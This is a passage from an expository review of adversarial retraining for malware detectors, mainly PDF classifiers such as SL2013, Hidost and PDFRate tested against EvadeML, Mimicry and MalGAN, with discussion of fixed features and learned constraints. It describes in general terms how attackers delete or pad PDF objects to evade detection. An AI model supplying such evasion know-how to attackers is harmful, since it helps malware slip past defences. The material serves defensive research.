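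The larger practical difference is when each method updates the model. Min-max training creates new attacks for each small batch of data and adjusts the network slightly after each batch. The retraining loop attacks the whole dataset, keeps all the evasions, and then trains a complete new classifier. This suits kernel SVMs, and Tong and colleagues knew of no other general way to train robust ones.

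Dyrmishi and colleagues describe a cheaper relative, adversarial fine-tuning, which trains a network normally for most of the time and on adversarial examples only at the end. Full adversarial training takes 8 to 10 times as much computation as ordinary training, so the saving is considerable. (They use "adversarial retraining" for a single round of attack and retraining, the version that failed on DCRat.)

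Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, criticize malware researchers for relying on basic retraining when they could use min-max training. They also suggest that a linear classifier may lose accuracy on earlier attacks as it adjusts to new ones. The retraining loop offers some protection against this because the old evasions stay in the training data, so misclassifying them raises the training loss. It can't help if the classifier is too simple to classify both old and new evasions correctly.

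### What the guarantee covers

Li and Vorobeychik prove that if the retraining loop ends because the attack finds nothing new, the final training loss is an upper bound on the lowest loss that any classifier of that type could achieve against the attacker. Their proof shows that the training loss also bounds the final classifier's own loss against the attacker. At the end of the loop, the training data already contains the attacker's reply to every malicious item, so the training loss includes the loss from all those replies, plus other terms that can't be negative.

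This limits the damage, but the limit may be high. In the three-feature example, the unrestricted loop can end with a working evasion. The theorem still holds there because the training loss includes the evasion that the classifier gets wrong. A defender should therefore check the final training loss as well as whether the loop ended.

The theorem also has conditions that are easy to break:

- The loop must end by itself. If the defender stops it after ten rounds, the attacker's latest replies may be missing from the training data.
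- The attack must find the best reply, and there must be only one.
- The defender may only add evasions. Adding them gives malicious items more weight, and a defender worried about false alarms might want to restore the old balance, but removing or reweighting them voids the guarantee.
- Each malicious item needs its own copy. If 1,000 malicious files all end at the same vector and the defender keeps one copy, the training loss counts one mistake where the attacker causes 1,000.

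Li and Vorobeychik relax the second condition to allow a search that sometimes misses the best reply. The ceiling then rises by an amount that depends on how often the search misses. For the 5,586 malicious training files in the PDF study, a 1% miss rate would raise the ceiling by about 76 mistakes at 95% confidence. That is tolerable, but the defender has to know the miss rate, which is hard to measure because nobody has found the replies that the search missed.

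Min-max training has no such guarantee. Li and Vorobeychik point out that the guarantee is lost when attacks alternate with small training steps, particularly if the adversarial examples replace the originals. Even where the theorem applies, it covers only the training data and the modeled attacker.

### Why defenders attack vectors instead of files

If the attacker in the model may differ from the real one, why not put a real attack in step 2? The main reason is cost. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured how long different attacks took to produce one adversarial example:

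| Task | Fast, unrealistic attack | Realistic attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification | 0.15 s | 0.57 s and 0.7 s | 3.8 and 4.7 |
| Botnet detection | 0.12 s | 0.95 s | 7.9 |
| Windows malware | 0.002 s | 45.3 s | 22,650 |

The extra computation is easily manageable for text but not for malware. Ten rounds of attacks on 5,586 files would take about two minutes at 0.002 seconds per file and 29 days at 45.3 seconds. These timings are for Windows programs, and the fast attack follows gradients, so they are only a rough guide to coordinate greedy on PDFs. EvadeML is slower still. At the speed mentioned earlier, one round over the whole training set would take a desktop computer about 11 weeks. When Tong and colleagues retrained with EvadeML, they attacked only 40 files per round, spread over two servers.

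Someone also has to build the realistic attack, and according to Dyrmishi and colleagues, attacks on malware detectors have to run in a sandbox to protect the defender's own machines. Even then, the attack may produce no examples to train on. *Phantomware* (2026) notes that for some malware no permitted edit evades the detector, while other samples yield many successful variants, so the defender can't choose how many examples to get or which malware they come from.

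The loop can also break when an attack is too slow to rerun during training. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) compares training on examples from a fast feature-space attack with training on examples from MalGuise, which edits real programs. The fast attack produced new examples for every batch. The MalGuise examples had to be generated in advance, against the undefended detector, so they did not reflect anything the detector learned during training. Training on them was therefore a single round of retraining, the same procedure that did so badly on DCRat.

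McFadden and colleagues build their attacks from pieces of code taken from harmless apps, and work out beforehand which features each piece adds. The attacker can then search feature vectors quickly while using only changes that are possible in a real app. This makes the argument about computing time weaker than when Tong and colleagues wrote, at least for attacks that only add code. The method still requires a library of such pieces, and the defender learns nothing about edits that are not in it.

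Some constraints make even a feature-space attack slow. FENCE, the realistic botnet attack in the table, also edits feature vectors. MoEvA2, another attack that edits vectors under detailed constraints, took 36 seconds per example on Windows malware, almost as long as editing the programs. Holding features fixed doesn't slow the attack this way, because the search has fewer features to try. Finding out which features to hold fixed takes the most work, but the defender can do it once, before the retraining loop begins.

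## Choosing the fixed features: by expert, by sandbox test or from data

A defender who includes a feature that attackers can change in the set S of fixed features leaves the classifier open to evasion through that feature. Leaving out a feature that they can't change lowers accuracy on ordinary files.

A set of fixed features that is too small is easier to notice, because it lowers accuracy on ordinary test files. The defender's own tests don't reveal a set that is too large, because ordinary test files contain no evasions and the simulated attack also leaves the wrongly fixed features unchanged. The defender discovers the weakness only by running a different attack, preferably on real files, or when someone exploits it.

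### Asking an expert

An expert on PDF malware would probably start with JavaScript, which most malicious PDFs use. Tong and colleagues therefore tried JavaScript-set retraining, a version of their method that holds only the JavaScript-related features fixed. For SL2013 these are four paths, including /OpenAction/JS and /Names/JavaScript.

This is a rather generous stand-in for an expert, because the four paths are among the eight that the automatic procedure had already found. An expert starting from all 6,087 paths might have chosen differently. The JavaScript set also does not fix any feature that malicious files without JavaScript need.

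In tabular data, some features look like obvious choices to fix, such as age, blood group and date of birth. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 53 studies and found that 33 stop the attacker from changing certain features, including some that are merely too expensive to change. Five of the studies let the attacker change only features with little effect on how the attack functions. This keeps the modified records realistic, but Dyrmishi and colleagues warn that it also narrows the search and may weaken the attack.

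Analysts can write down relations between features as well. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, provide a small language for this, with arithmetic, comparisons, "and" and "or". A rule can also refer to a feature's original value, so the language can express fixed and add-only features too. Their analysis of three datasets produced these constraints:

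| Dataset | Fixed features | Relations between features |
|---|---|---|
| Credit requests | 19 | 10 |
| Botnet traffic | 324 | 360 |
| Windows malware | 88 | 7 |

One of the credit relations is the formula for a loan's monthly installment:

I = L × R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)

where L is the amount, R the interest rate per month and T the number of months. A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month costs $332 a month over 36 months. An attacker who stretches the term to 60 months must also lower the installment to $222, or the request contradicts itself.

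A standard gradient attack fooled a neural network on 22% of the credit requests and all the botnet traffic, but none of the resulting vectors satisfied these constraints. The networks were still vulnerable to MoEvA2, which searches for evasions that satisfy the constraints and found valid ones for 97% of the credit requests and all the botnet traffic.

For malware, the choice of fixed features should depend on who the attacker is. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proposes hand-picked features that its authors consider difficult to change without the malware's source code. This choice makes sense against someone who disguises a program they bought or copied, but the person who wrote the program has the source code and may find them easy to change.

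Experts may also restrict the direction in which a feature can change. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) assumes that attackers can increase a feature's value, for example by making the file larger or adding calls to system functions, but can't decrease it without breaking the program. In Bodmas, a dataset of Windows programs, it treats 17 features as modifiable. Similarly, the Android attacks of McFadden and colleagues only add code, so they can switch features on but not off.

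An attack may leave some features unchanged even though an attacker could change them. In its Android experiments, *Empirical Analysis* limits the attacker to the 200 or 1,000 most significant of 16,978 features, chosen by a statistical method to make the attack work better. This is reasonable for an attack, but a defender who treated the remaining features (at least 15,978) as fixed would leave the model undefended against attacks that change them.

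### Deleting objects to see what breaks

Tong and colleagues find their main set by experiment. They take one malicious PDF at a time and sort its structural paths into conserved and free:

1. Delete the object at a path, rebuild the file and open it in the sandbox. If the sandbox still detects malicious behavior, the path is free. Otherwise it is a candidate. If several objects share the path, delete them together, so that the feature really changes from 1 to 0.
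2. Take each candidate and replace its object with one from a benign PDF. If the malware still works, the path is free after all.
3. For every deletion, record which other paths disappear. These are the deleted path's dependents, as /OpenAction/JS is a dependent of /OpenAction.

A path therefore counts as conserved only if the malware stops working both when the object at that path is missing and when a harmless object replaces it.

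The replacement test is questionable because SL2013 records only whether a path exists, and replacing the object leaves the path in place. If the malware needs an object at that path but any object will do, deletion breaks the malware and replacement doesn't. The procedure then labels the path free, although the attacker can't set the feature to 0. This mistake makes S smaller, which lowers accuracy but doesn't expose the classifier to more attacks.

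Deleting one object at a time can also give wrong results. If a file contains the same malicious script in two places, deleting either copy leaves the other one running. The test then marks both paths as free, although the attacker can't delete both. The procedure also doesn't include moving a script to another path, so it can label a replaceable path as conserved.

The results also depend on the sandbox, because the test counts malware as working if the sandbox detects a known sign of malicious behavior. If a deletion hid that sign without stopping the harm, a free feature would look conserved. The results depend on the seed files as well, since malware that exploits a different flaw may need different objects.

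### Merging the results into one set

Each file produces its own list of conserved paths, and the lists conflict, because one malicious PDF may need an object that is irrelevant in another. Tong and colleagues merge them with an algorithm they call forward elimination. It starts with every path that is conserved in at least one file, and drops a path if

(files in which it is free) ≥ β × (files in which it is conserved)

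They set β to 3, so a path that is conserved in 10 files stays only if it is free in fewer than 30. Their description in words says "greater than", which would also keep a path that is free in exactly 30. Files that don't contain the path don't affect the result.

With β = 3, a path stays in the fixed set if more than a quarter of the files that contain it need it. This threshold is so low that, in the example with 10 and 25 files, an attacker could delete the supposedly fixed path from 71% of the files that have it. Tong and colleagues accept this because they would rather keep a path that some of the malware needs. Setting β to 1 would require more than half of the files to need the path. Real attackers could then delete fewer of the supposedly fixed paths, but the simulated attacker could break more of the malware.

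A separate fixed set for each file would avoid the conflict. The retraining loop could handle this, since it attacks each file separately. But the defender would have to test all 5,586 malicious training files in the sandbox, object by object, instead of a small sample.

When the algorithm drops a path from the conserved set, it also drops every path below it, whatever its own count, because an attacker who can delete an object can also delete everything under it. Suppose 40 files have an /OpenAction entry, which launches the malicious script in 10 of them and only sets the opening page in the other 30. The algorithm drops /OpenAction because it is conserved in 10 files and free in 30. It then drops /OpenAction/JS too, even if every file that contains /OpenAction/JS needs it. This makes the simulated attacker too strong, because it can delete both paths from the 10 files that need them to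 run the script.

### The sets for the three detectors

| Detector | Related to JavaScript | Other conserved features |
|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (8) | /Names/JavaScript, /Names/JavaScript/Names, /Names/JavaScript/Names/JS, /OpenAction/JS | /Names, /OpenAction, /OpenAction/S, /Pages |
| Hidost (7) | the same four paths | /Names, /OpenAction, /Pages |
| PDFRate-B (4) | count_javascript, count_js | count_box_other, count_page |

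About half of the features in each set involve JavaScript, and most of the others support the script in some way. For instance, /Names and /OpenAction lead to it, and a PDF without /Pages has no list of pages. An expert could easily overlook these features because benign files also have them.

Only the SL2013 set comes directly from the procedure above. Tong and colleagues get the Hidost set by applying Hidost's rules for merging similar paths to the eight paths, which leaves seven. For PDFRate-B, they delete each conserved path in turn from the individual files and see which of the detector's features change from 1 to 0. They then merge the results by forward elimination. The same method would work for any PDF detector with binary features.

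This shortcut can put features in S that the malware doesn't need, because a feature may disappear along with an object the malware needs. For example, count_box_other appears to count page boundaries of unusual sizes, so deleting the pages would set it to 0. But an attacker might also be able to set it to 0 by giving the pages a standard size, and there is no obvious reason why that would stop a script from running.

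The effect of such mistakes is hard to judge. Tong and colleagues retrained with each of the automatic and JavaScript sets, and neither set was better for every detector. They leave open how sensitive the result is to small changes in S.

### Why ordinary feature selection fails

Testing files in a sandbox takes a lot of work, so a learning algorithm that could pick the fixed features from the training data would be convenient. Tong and colleagues tried this with sparse regularization, training a linear classifier with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty pushes the weights of less useful features to exactly zero, so a stronger penalty leaves fewer features. The researchers first adjusted the penalty until the number of remaining features matched the number of conserved ones, then weakened it until the selection included all the conserved features.

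| Detector | Conserved features | Found in a selection of the same size | Selection needed to include them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 8 | 3 | 510 of 6,087 |
| Hidost | 7 | 3 | 154 of 961 |
| PDFRate-B | 4 | 1 | 83 of 135 |

Fixing all 510 features of SL2013 would cover the eight conserved ones but also 502 others, many of which attackers can presumably change. For PDFRate-B, a defender would have to fix 61% of all features to cover the four conserved ones.

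The method fails because it selects features that separate the two classes in the training data, whether or not the malware needs them. A missing author name, for example, is a good sign of malware only until attackers start filling it in. Conversely, the malware needs /Pages, but that feature barely separates the classes. Redundancy probably also contributes. A file with /Names/JavaScript/Names/JS must also have the three paths above it, so a sparse classifier is unlikely to keep all four.

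The eight features that the method selected for SL2013 also made a poor detector, which EvadeML evaded easily. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016) had similarly found that, for Android malware, reducing the number of features did not help a neural network resist evasion, while retraining on adversarial examples looked promising.

### Learning which combinations are possible

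Data can be more useful for finding relations between features. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* uses an algorithm by Leslie Valiant, which starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes each rule that any real example breaks. Suppose a dataset of network connections contains the service SSH only over the protocol TCP, NTP only over UDP, and DNS over both. The remaining rules forbid SSH over UDP and NTP over TCP, and allow the other combinations. The algorithm needs no examples of impossible connections, which datasets rarely include.

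The algorithm learned 5,330 constraints on a network intrusion dataset and 1,995 on a phishing dataset. Up to 82% of the examples from a standard gradient attack violated them. When the algorithm learned from the training data alone, only 1.7% of the real examples in the intrusion test set and 0.45% of those in the phishing test set violated a constraint.

Some of the learned constraints match what network experts know, such as the rule that a rejected connection transfers no data. Others describe the habits of particular attackers. One links certain failed connections to attempts on many different machines, a pattern that appeared almost only in scans for open services. A future attacker could presumably scan differently, so a defender who enforced this rule would remain vulnerable to such scans.

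The method also scales badly, because the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of features. The study cut one dataset from 41 features to 11 and the other from 48 to 10, which lowered the intrusion model's accuracy from 77% to 70%. For the 6,087 binary features of SL2013, even the simplest version would start with 2^6,087 rules.

Even perfect rules of this kind would not identify the fixed features, because a dataset doesn't show which records an attacker could turn into which others. For example, someone still has to decide that a loan applicant's age is fixed. Applicants aged 30 and 50 are both valid, so no rule learned from their records will stop a simulated attack from changing an applicant's age from 30 to 50.

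Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, use a more flexible type of rule from database research, the denial constraint, which lists conditions that can't all hold for a pair of records. For example, it might forbid two bank customers from having the same number of earlier contacts but different outcomes of the last marketing campaign. If the bank has never contacted one of them, that customer's outcome is "unknown", so the other customer's outcome must also be "unknown" if they have no earlier contacts.

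Valiant's algorithm drops a constraint after a single violation, so one malformed record can remove a useful constraint. CaFA's mining tool accepts constraints with a violation rate of up to 1%. CaFA then ranks the constraints, preferring short ones with strong support in the data and few violations, and keeps the highest-ranked.

To compare sets of constraints, Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how many genuine records each set accepts. They also took records that satisfied the constraints, deliberately broke one of four rules that people had written by hand, and counted how often the learned constraints caught the error. The results for the bank data were:

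| Constraints | Number | Genuine records accepted | Broken records caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's algorithm | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Denial constraints, smallest set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints, chosen set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints, largest set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

These columns correspond to the two mistakes a defender can make. Constraints that reject genuine records prevent the simulated attacker from producing some records a real one could, and constraints that miss broken records let it produce impossible ones. On this dataset, Valiant's constraints almost never reject genuine records but miss most broken ones.

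The choice of constraints strongly affects how robust a model appears. CaFA's attack on the bank model succeeded about 78% of the time under loose denial constraints and about 30% of the time under a set close to the chosen one. But the chosen set also rejects almost 12% of genuine customers, so part of the apparent gain in robustness may come from forbidding changes that are possible. Apparent robustness also depends on the quality of the attack. On the phishing data, CaFA's attack succeeded 87.6% of the time under Valiant's constraints, whereas *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* had reported at most 60%.

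In *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025) also propose a way to learn constraints from data. Their attack uses constraints to search for a single change that fools a model on many inputs at once. It can handle nonlinear constraints, such as a limit on the ratio of two features, as long as they are differentiable. Like CaFA, it is mainly a tool for testing models. Ben-Tov and colleagues discuss retraining on CaFA's examples but warn that generating them for every batch may take too long.

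Ben-Tov and colleagues also tested whether the mined constraints help when attackers modify real phishing pages. They computed evasive feature vectors for 11 pages from the web and tried to edit the pages by hand to match. This worked for up to about 55% of the pages. The attack did no better with the mined constraints than when it ignored them and changed as few features as possible. The mining had produced coarse rules, such as that a web address can't contain more digits than characters, but not subtler ones about how the shares of different kinds of links on a page depend on each other.

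## What retraining did for four PDF malware detectors

Tong and colleagues retrained each of their four detectors in several ways, then ran EvadeML again on each retrained version, using the same 100 malicious test files each time. This is a much harder test than replaying old evasions, because EvadeML uses the retrained detector's own scores to guide its search.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) report in *Feature Conservation in Adversarial Classifier Evasion*, an earlier version of the study, that each generation of that search has 48 variants of a file and that the search stops after at most 20 generations, which makes at most 960 variants per seed. A robustness of 100% therefore means that EvadeML found no evasion for any seed within this limit, though a longer search might find some.

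### Robustness against EvadeML

The comparison includes fixed-feature and JavaScript-set retraining, along with two other methods. Free-feature retraining simulates an attacker who can change every feature, and real-attack retraining uses EvadeML itself. The table gives the share of seeds for which EvadeML failed, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Training | SL2013 | Hidost | PDFRate-R | PDFRate-B |
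|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 16% (10–24) | 2% (1–7) | 2% (1–7) | 100% (96–100) |
| Free-feature | 62% (52–71) | 70% (60–78) | 100% (96–100) | 100% (96–100) |
| Fixed-feature | 87% (79–92) | 100% (96–100) | undefined | 100% (96–100) |
| JavaScript-set | 100% (96–100) | 53% (43–62) | undefined | 100% (96–100) |
| Real-attack | 96% (90–98) | 98% (93–99) | 96% (90–98) | 100% (96–100) |

The intervals treat the seeds as independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

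The 16% for the original SL2013 corrects an earlier result. Xu and colleagues had reported evading the detector with all 500 of their seeds, but Tong and colleagues found an error in how EvadeML extracted features. After they fixed it, the attack succeeded on 84 of the 100 test seeds.

Real-attack retraining did well on every detector, as expected when the training and test attacks are the same. For SL2013, it took ten rounds and about six days. It stopped when EvadeML could no longer evade the detector with any of the 40 training seeds, but EvadeML still succeeded with four of the 100 test seeds. This is plausible because an attack with a true success rate of several percent can fail on 40 seeds in a row.

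Free-feature retraining helped SL2013 and Hidost but left each with a serious weakness. EvadeML still got past the retrained SL2013 with 38 seeds and past the retrained Hidost with 30. Tong and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too much broken malware and too few of the evasions a real attacker can build.

Fixing the conserved features closed most of the gap on SL2013 and all of it on Hidost. Two of SL2013's features, the paths /Names/JavaScript/Names/JS and /Names/JavaScript/Names/S, show how this can help. They always occur together in the training data, so ordinary training can't determine which is the more reliable sign of malware. EvadeML sometimes deletes the second path without breaking the malware, but the first is conserved. A simulated attacker who can change every feature may delete both and leave a vector that looks like an ordinary document. If the first path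 is fixed, the attacker can delete only the second, which gives the defender a training example with a change that real attacks make.

On SL2013, 13 seeds still evaded the detector after fixed-feature retraining, compared with four after real-attack retraining. The confidence intervals overlap slightly, so the ranking of these two methods is less certain than their improvement over free-feature retraining. On Hidost, the difference between 100% and 98% is not meaningful.

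In the earlier version of the study, Tong and colleagues tried an extra step after fixed-feature retraining. For each benign training file, they picked a malicious file at random and copied its features onto the benign file's vector. This gives a vector with the malware's features and plenty of harmless content, roughly what an attacker would get by padding a malicious PDF. Training once more with 4,496 of these vectors raised SL2013's robustness from 87% to 94%. The table excludes this step.

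The PDFRate results suggest that feature-space retraining does not always need fixed features. On PDFRate-R, whose features are real numbers, free-feature retraining stopped every EvadeML attack. It did slightly better than retraining on EvadeML, though four seeds are too few to support a ranking. There is no fixed-feature result to compare, since conserved features have to be binary.

Turning all non-zero feature values into 1 made PDFRate-B resist every attack before any retraining, which Tong and colleagues call surprising. One possible explanation, which they don't test, is that binary values limit how far a single feature can move a file. PDFRate-R rescales each feature to a common spread, so a count 30 standard deviations above the average adds 900 to the squared distance from an average file. In PDFRate-B, all 135 features together can add at most 135. An attacker who inflates a few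 counts might therefore move a file so far from the malicious reference files in PDFRate-R that those files hardly raise its score, but could not do this in PDFRate-B.

Only SL2013 and Hidost provide evidence that fixing features improves robustness to EvadeML. They are versions of one design and use the same learning algorithm, so their results are not independent confirmation.

### How strong to make the simulated attacker

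For free-feature retraining on SL2013, Tong and colleagues found that the stronger simulated attacker (λ = 0.005) produced a more robust detector than the weaker one (λ = 0.05). But retraining against it took so many rounds to converge that the training time approached that of retraining with EvadeML, which removes much of the reason for attacking vectors. The extra robustness was also fragile, because the median score of the attacked files in the EvadeML test was only slightly above zero, so many of the files the detector caught were close to evading it.

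With the conserved features fixed and λ at 0.005, the retraining loop converged after 220 rounds and added 4,461 evasions to the training data. The EvadeML version added at most 40 per round for ten rounds, less than a tenth as many. Fixed-feature retraining was still considerably faster because it didn't need a virtual machine to open PDFs. The median score of the attacked files rose to just under 1, and the 25th percentile was above zero.

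In the earlier version's test on SL2013, penalizing changes to some features more heavily, without fixing any, did not give the defender the same benefit. The attacker's penalty was 0.5 for changing a feature that was at least as common in malicious files as in benign ones, and 0.05 for changing any other. The retrained detector had a robustness of 10%, compared with 16% for the original.

The result is weaker evidence against weighted penalties than it seems. Every change carried a penalty of at least 0.05, so this attacker was never stronger than the one with a flat penalty of 0.05, and for many features it was ten times as restricted. A fairer test would have lowered the penalty to 0.005 for most changes and raised it only for the suspicious features. Those features were also poorly chosen, because the selection relied on how often features occur. Both /Names/JavaScript/Names/JS and /Names/JavaScript/Names/S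 would get the same penalty, although the malware needs only the first.

### The cost on ordinary files

All the retrained versions of SL2013 look excellent on AUC alone. The table compares them with two detectors that use only eight features each.

| Version of SL2013 | Robustness to EvadeML | AUC on unattacked files |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 16% | above 99.9% |
| Real-attack retraining | 96% | above 99.9% |
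| Free-feature retraining | 62% | above 99% |
| Fixed-feature retraining | 87% | well above 99% |
| Only the 8 conserved features | 100% | just under 95% |
| Only 8 statistically selected features | 20% | above 99% |

Free-feature retraining reduced accuracy at low false positive rates, where a malware detector has to operate. At those rates, the retrained SL2013 caught less malware than either the original or the version retrained on EvadeML. Tong and colleagues report a loss of accuracy on the other detectors too. PDFRate-R's robustness rose from 2% to 100% in exchange. Retraining PDFRate-B would not make it more robust against EvadeML, which already failed against the original.

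As in the three-feature example, an unrestricted attacker adds vectors to the training data that resemble ordinary documents but are labeled malicious. Fixing the conserved features keeps many of these vectors out. This repaired much of the damage on Hidost and also improved the curve for PDFRate-B. Tong and colleagues describe Hidost's improvement on ordinary files as significant. Fixing features can therefore be useful even when it doesn't increase robustness.

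It is harder to judge how close the repaired curves come to the originals. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a detector can flag at most four of the 4,459 benign test files, so a few unusual documents can change this part of the curve considerably.

The two kinds of result are also hard to combine, because the robustness figures all assume a threshold of zero, whereas a curve of true against false positives covers every threshold. A defender who finds too many false alarms at zero has to raise the threshold, which lets through some attacked files that scored just above zero. For SL2013 after free-feature retraining, even a small increase would let many more attacks through, because the median attacked file scored barely above zero. After fixed-feature retraining, the median was near 1, so a threshold of 0.5 would still stop more than half of the attacks. But that is well short of 87%, and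 the study doesn't report robustness at the threshold that would give an acceptable false positive rate.

A later reproduction suggests that this matters. *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a false positive rate of 4.96% for the conserved-feature classifier, which would produce almost 5,000 false alarms in Smutz and Stavrou's network traffic. Liu and colleagues' own detector analyzes the contents of PDF objects and the references between them. They report a rate of 0.07% for it, which would produce about 70 false alarms in the same traffic.

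The 4.96% comes from researchers who were presenting a competing detector, and they say that experts chose the conserved features, although Tong and colleagues found them with a sandbox. It is therefore unclear how closely the reproduction follows the original. Still, the figure is about 50 times the 0.1% limit for detectors in production, so the classifier would exceed that limit even if the reproduction had inflated the figure tenfold.

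### A detector with only the conserved features

A defender could discard every feature except the conserved ones, which attackers struggle to change. Tong and colleagues trained a version of SL2013 on its eight conserved features alone, and EvadeML failed on all 100 seeds. They regard this result as true almost by construction. EvadeML can add any amount of harmless content, but the detector ignores it, and deleting the paths that the detector does use tends to break the malware.

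The detector that used eight features selected by an ordinary learning algorithm separated malicious and benign test files with an AUC above 99%, but EvadeML evaded it with 80 of the 100 seeds. A defender who looked only at ordinary test data would have picked this detector over the one that EvadeML couldn't evade.

Ignoring the other 6,079 features makes the detector less accurate, though. At a false positive rate of 4%, it misses 11% of the malware, or about 580 of the 5,276 malicious test files, compared with about 740 (14%) for a rule that flags every file with JavaScript. The automatic procedure therefore found features that improve on checking for JavaScript alone, but most of the detector's ability to catch malware comes from a rule that anyone familiar with PDF malware could have written.

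A better learning algorithm also can't do much about the false alarms, because eight yes-or-no features allow at most 256 different vectors. Fixed-feature retraining keeps the free features, which differ between many files that share the same eight values. On SL2013, this raised the AUC from just under 95% to well above 99%, but it also let EvadeML succeed with 13 seeds.

### The JavaScript set against the automatic set

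If a short list of JavaScript features worked as well as the automatic set, defenders could skip the sandbox tests. The two structural detectors give contradictory answers:

| Fixed features | SL2013 | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 70% |
| Four JavaScript paths | 100% | 53% |
| Automatic set (eight or seven paths) | 87% | 100% |

Retraining with the JavaScript set held fixed worked best on SL2013, where it beat even retraining on EvadeML. On Hidost, it did worse than retraining with no features fixed. The PDFRate-B results don't show which approach is better, because every version of that detector resisted every attack.

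Chance in which seeds were selected is unlikely to explain this reversal. Of the same 100 seeds tested on both versions of SL2013, 13 evaded the version with the automatic set and none evaded the version with the JavaScript set. If the two versions were equally robust, all 13 would evade the same one only about once in 4,000 trials. On Hidost, 47 seeds evaded the JavaScript version and none evaded the other, which is even less likely to be due to chance.

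This calculation covers only the classifiers that Tong and colleagues tested. The simulated attack tries features in random order from random starting points, and each round of retraining depends on the evasions from earlier rounds. A second run with the same fixed features could therefore produce a noticeably different classifier. The study seems to report one classifier for each combination, so some of the reversal may come from the training run rather than the choice of features.

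Tong and colleagues don't explain why the order flips, so what follows is conjecture. On SL2013, the automatic set may fix too many paths. It includes some, such as /OpenAction, that some of the malicious files don't need. The simulated attacker therefore never deletes /OpenAction, but EvadeML can delete it from those files. With only the JavaScript paths fixed, the defender does train against that deletion.

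The same argument should apply to Hidost, so something else would have to outweigh it there, possibly Hidost's smaller feature set. At λ = 0.005, an attacker can make up to about 400 changes, which is 7% of SL2013's features but 42% of Hidost's. Because the simulated attacker can change much more of a Hidost vector, it may matter more that the remaining features keep the vector realistic. That would fit the poor result for the JavaScript set, but it doesn't explain why fixing four paths was worse than fixing none. Retraining each detector several times, and with other subsets of the conserved features, would be a fairly easy way to test these ideas.

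Tong and colleagues' experiment is also a weak test of an expert against an automatic procedure, because it compares the JavaScript set with a larger automatic set that contains it.

The automatic set had an advantage of its own because EvadeML deletes and replaces objects as the procedure that found this set does, and uses the same sandbox to decide whether the malware still works. Tong and colleagues also took the 40 files for the procedure from the same collection of seeds as the 100 test files. If the sandbox wrongly marks the malware as broken after an object is deleted, the defender will treat that object's path as conserved, and EvadeML will reject every variant without that path. The detector would then appear robust in the test to an attack that might work on a victim's computer.

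The automatic set would be the safer choice for a defender choosing today, since its worst result was 87% and the JavaScript set's was 53%. But the evidence for this comes from Hidost alone, and from an attack that resembles the procedure that produced the automatic set.

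## Attacks the retrained PDF detectors had not been trained on

A defender who retrains against a simulated attack hopes to stop many real attacks, not only the one used for testing. *A Framework for Validating Models of Evasion Attacks on Machine Learning* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017), another early version of the PDF study, proposes a way to measure how well a simulated attack stands in for a real one. The method is to retrain one detector on the real attack and another on the simulated attack, then run the real attack against both. A smaller gap in robustness means the simulated attack is a better stand-in. On SL2013 with EvadeML, for example, the gap is 34 percentage points for free-feature retraining and 9 for fixed-feature retraining. If there are several real attacks, the method uses the largest gap.

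The final study tests five more attacks but doesn't compute this gap for them, because EvadeML is still the only real attack used for retraining. The results therefore show how well each kind of retraining carries over to attacks not used in training, not how robust a detector could become if the defender trained it on them.

| Attack | What the attacker knows | What the attack does | Detectors |
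|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicry, Mimicry+ | the features, and scores for finished files | makes a malicious PDF resemble a benign one | both PDFRate versions |
| MalGAN | the features, and labels | adds features to a malicious file | SL2013, Hidost, PDFRate-B |
| Reverse mimicry | nothing about the detector | puts a malicious script into a benign PDF | all four |
| Custom attack | a flaw in PDFRate's feature extraction | hides tag names from the detector | both PDFRate versions |

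Most of the detectors retrained on EvadeML did not withstand the other attacks, even though EvadeML can also delete objects.

### Mimicry and Mimicry+

For each malicious file, Mimicry picks 30 benign PDFs at random. It merges the features of each one with those of the malicious file, then injects content into the malicious file to match the merged features. The detector scores the 30 results, and only the file with the most benign score goes to the sandbox.

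With this order, the attack fails if the best-scoring file is broken, even if one of the other 29 works and also evades the detector. Tong and colleagues therefore wrote Mimicry+, which discards the broken files before comparing scores. It also imitates the 30 benign PDFs with the most benign scores instead of a random 30.

The original Mimicry attack had little effect on the PDFRate detectors retrained on EvadeML. Mimicry+ evaded the retrained PDFRate-R with 94 of the 100 seeds, compared with four for EvadeML. Tong and colleagues reported in 2019 that free-feature retraining stopped Mimicry+ on every seed.

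The difference probably comes from knowledge of the features rather than the number of attempts, since EvadeML can try up to 960 variants of a seed and Mimicry+ only 30. EvadeML makes random changes and uses the scores to see which ones helped, while Mimicry+ starts with a list of the vectors this detector scores as most benign and moves the seed toward them.

PDFRate-B's robustness to Mimicry+ was 84% without retraining and 100% after either free-feature or fixed-feature retraining. The 84% is labeled as the result of real-attack retraining, but EvadeML never evaded PDFRate-B and so produced no examples to train on. Retraining PDFRate-B therefore helped against Mimicry+, even though it was not needed against EvadeML, but fixing features added no further benefit against this attack.

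### MalGAN

Hu and Tan designed the MalGAN attack (*Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, 2017) for an attacker who cannot access the detector's structure or parameters. In the PDF study, this attacker knows the features and sees only the detector's labels, not its scores.

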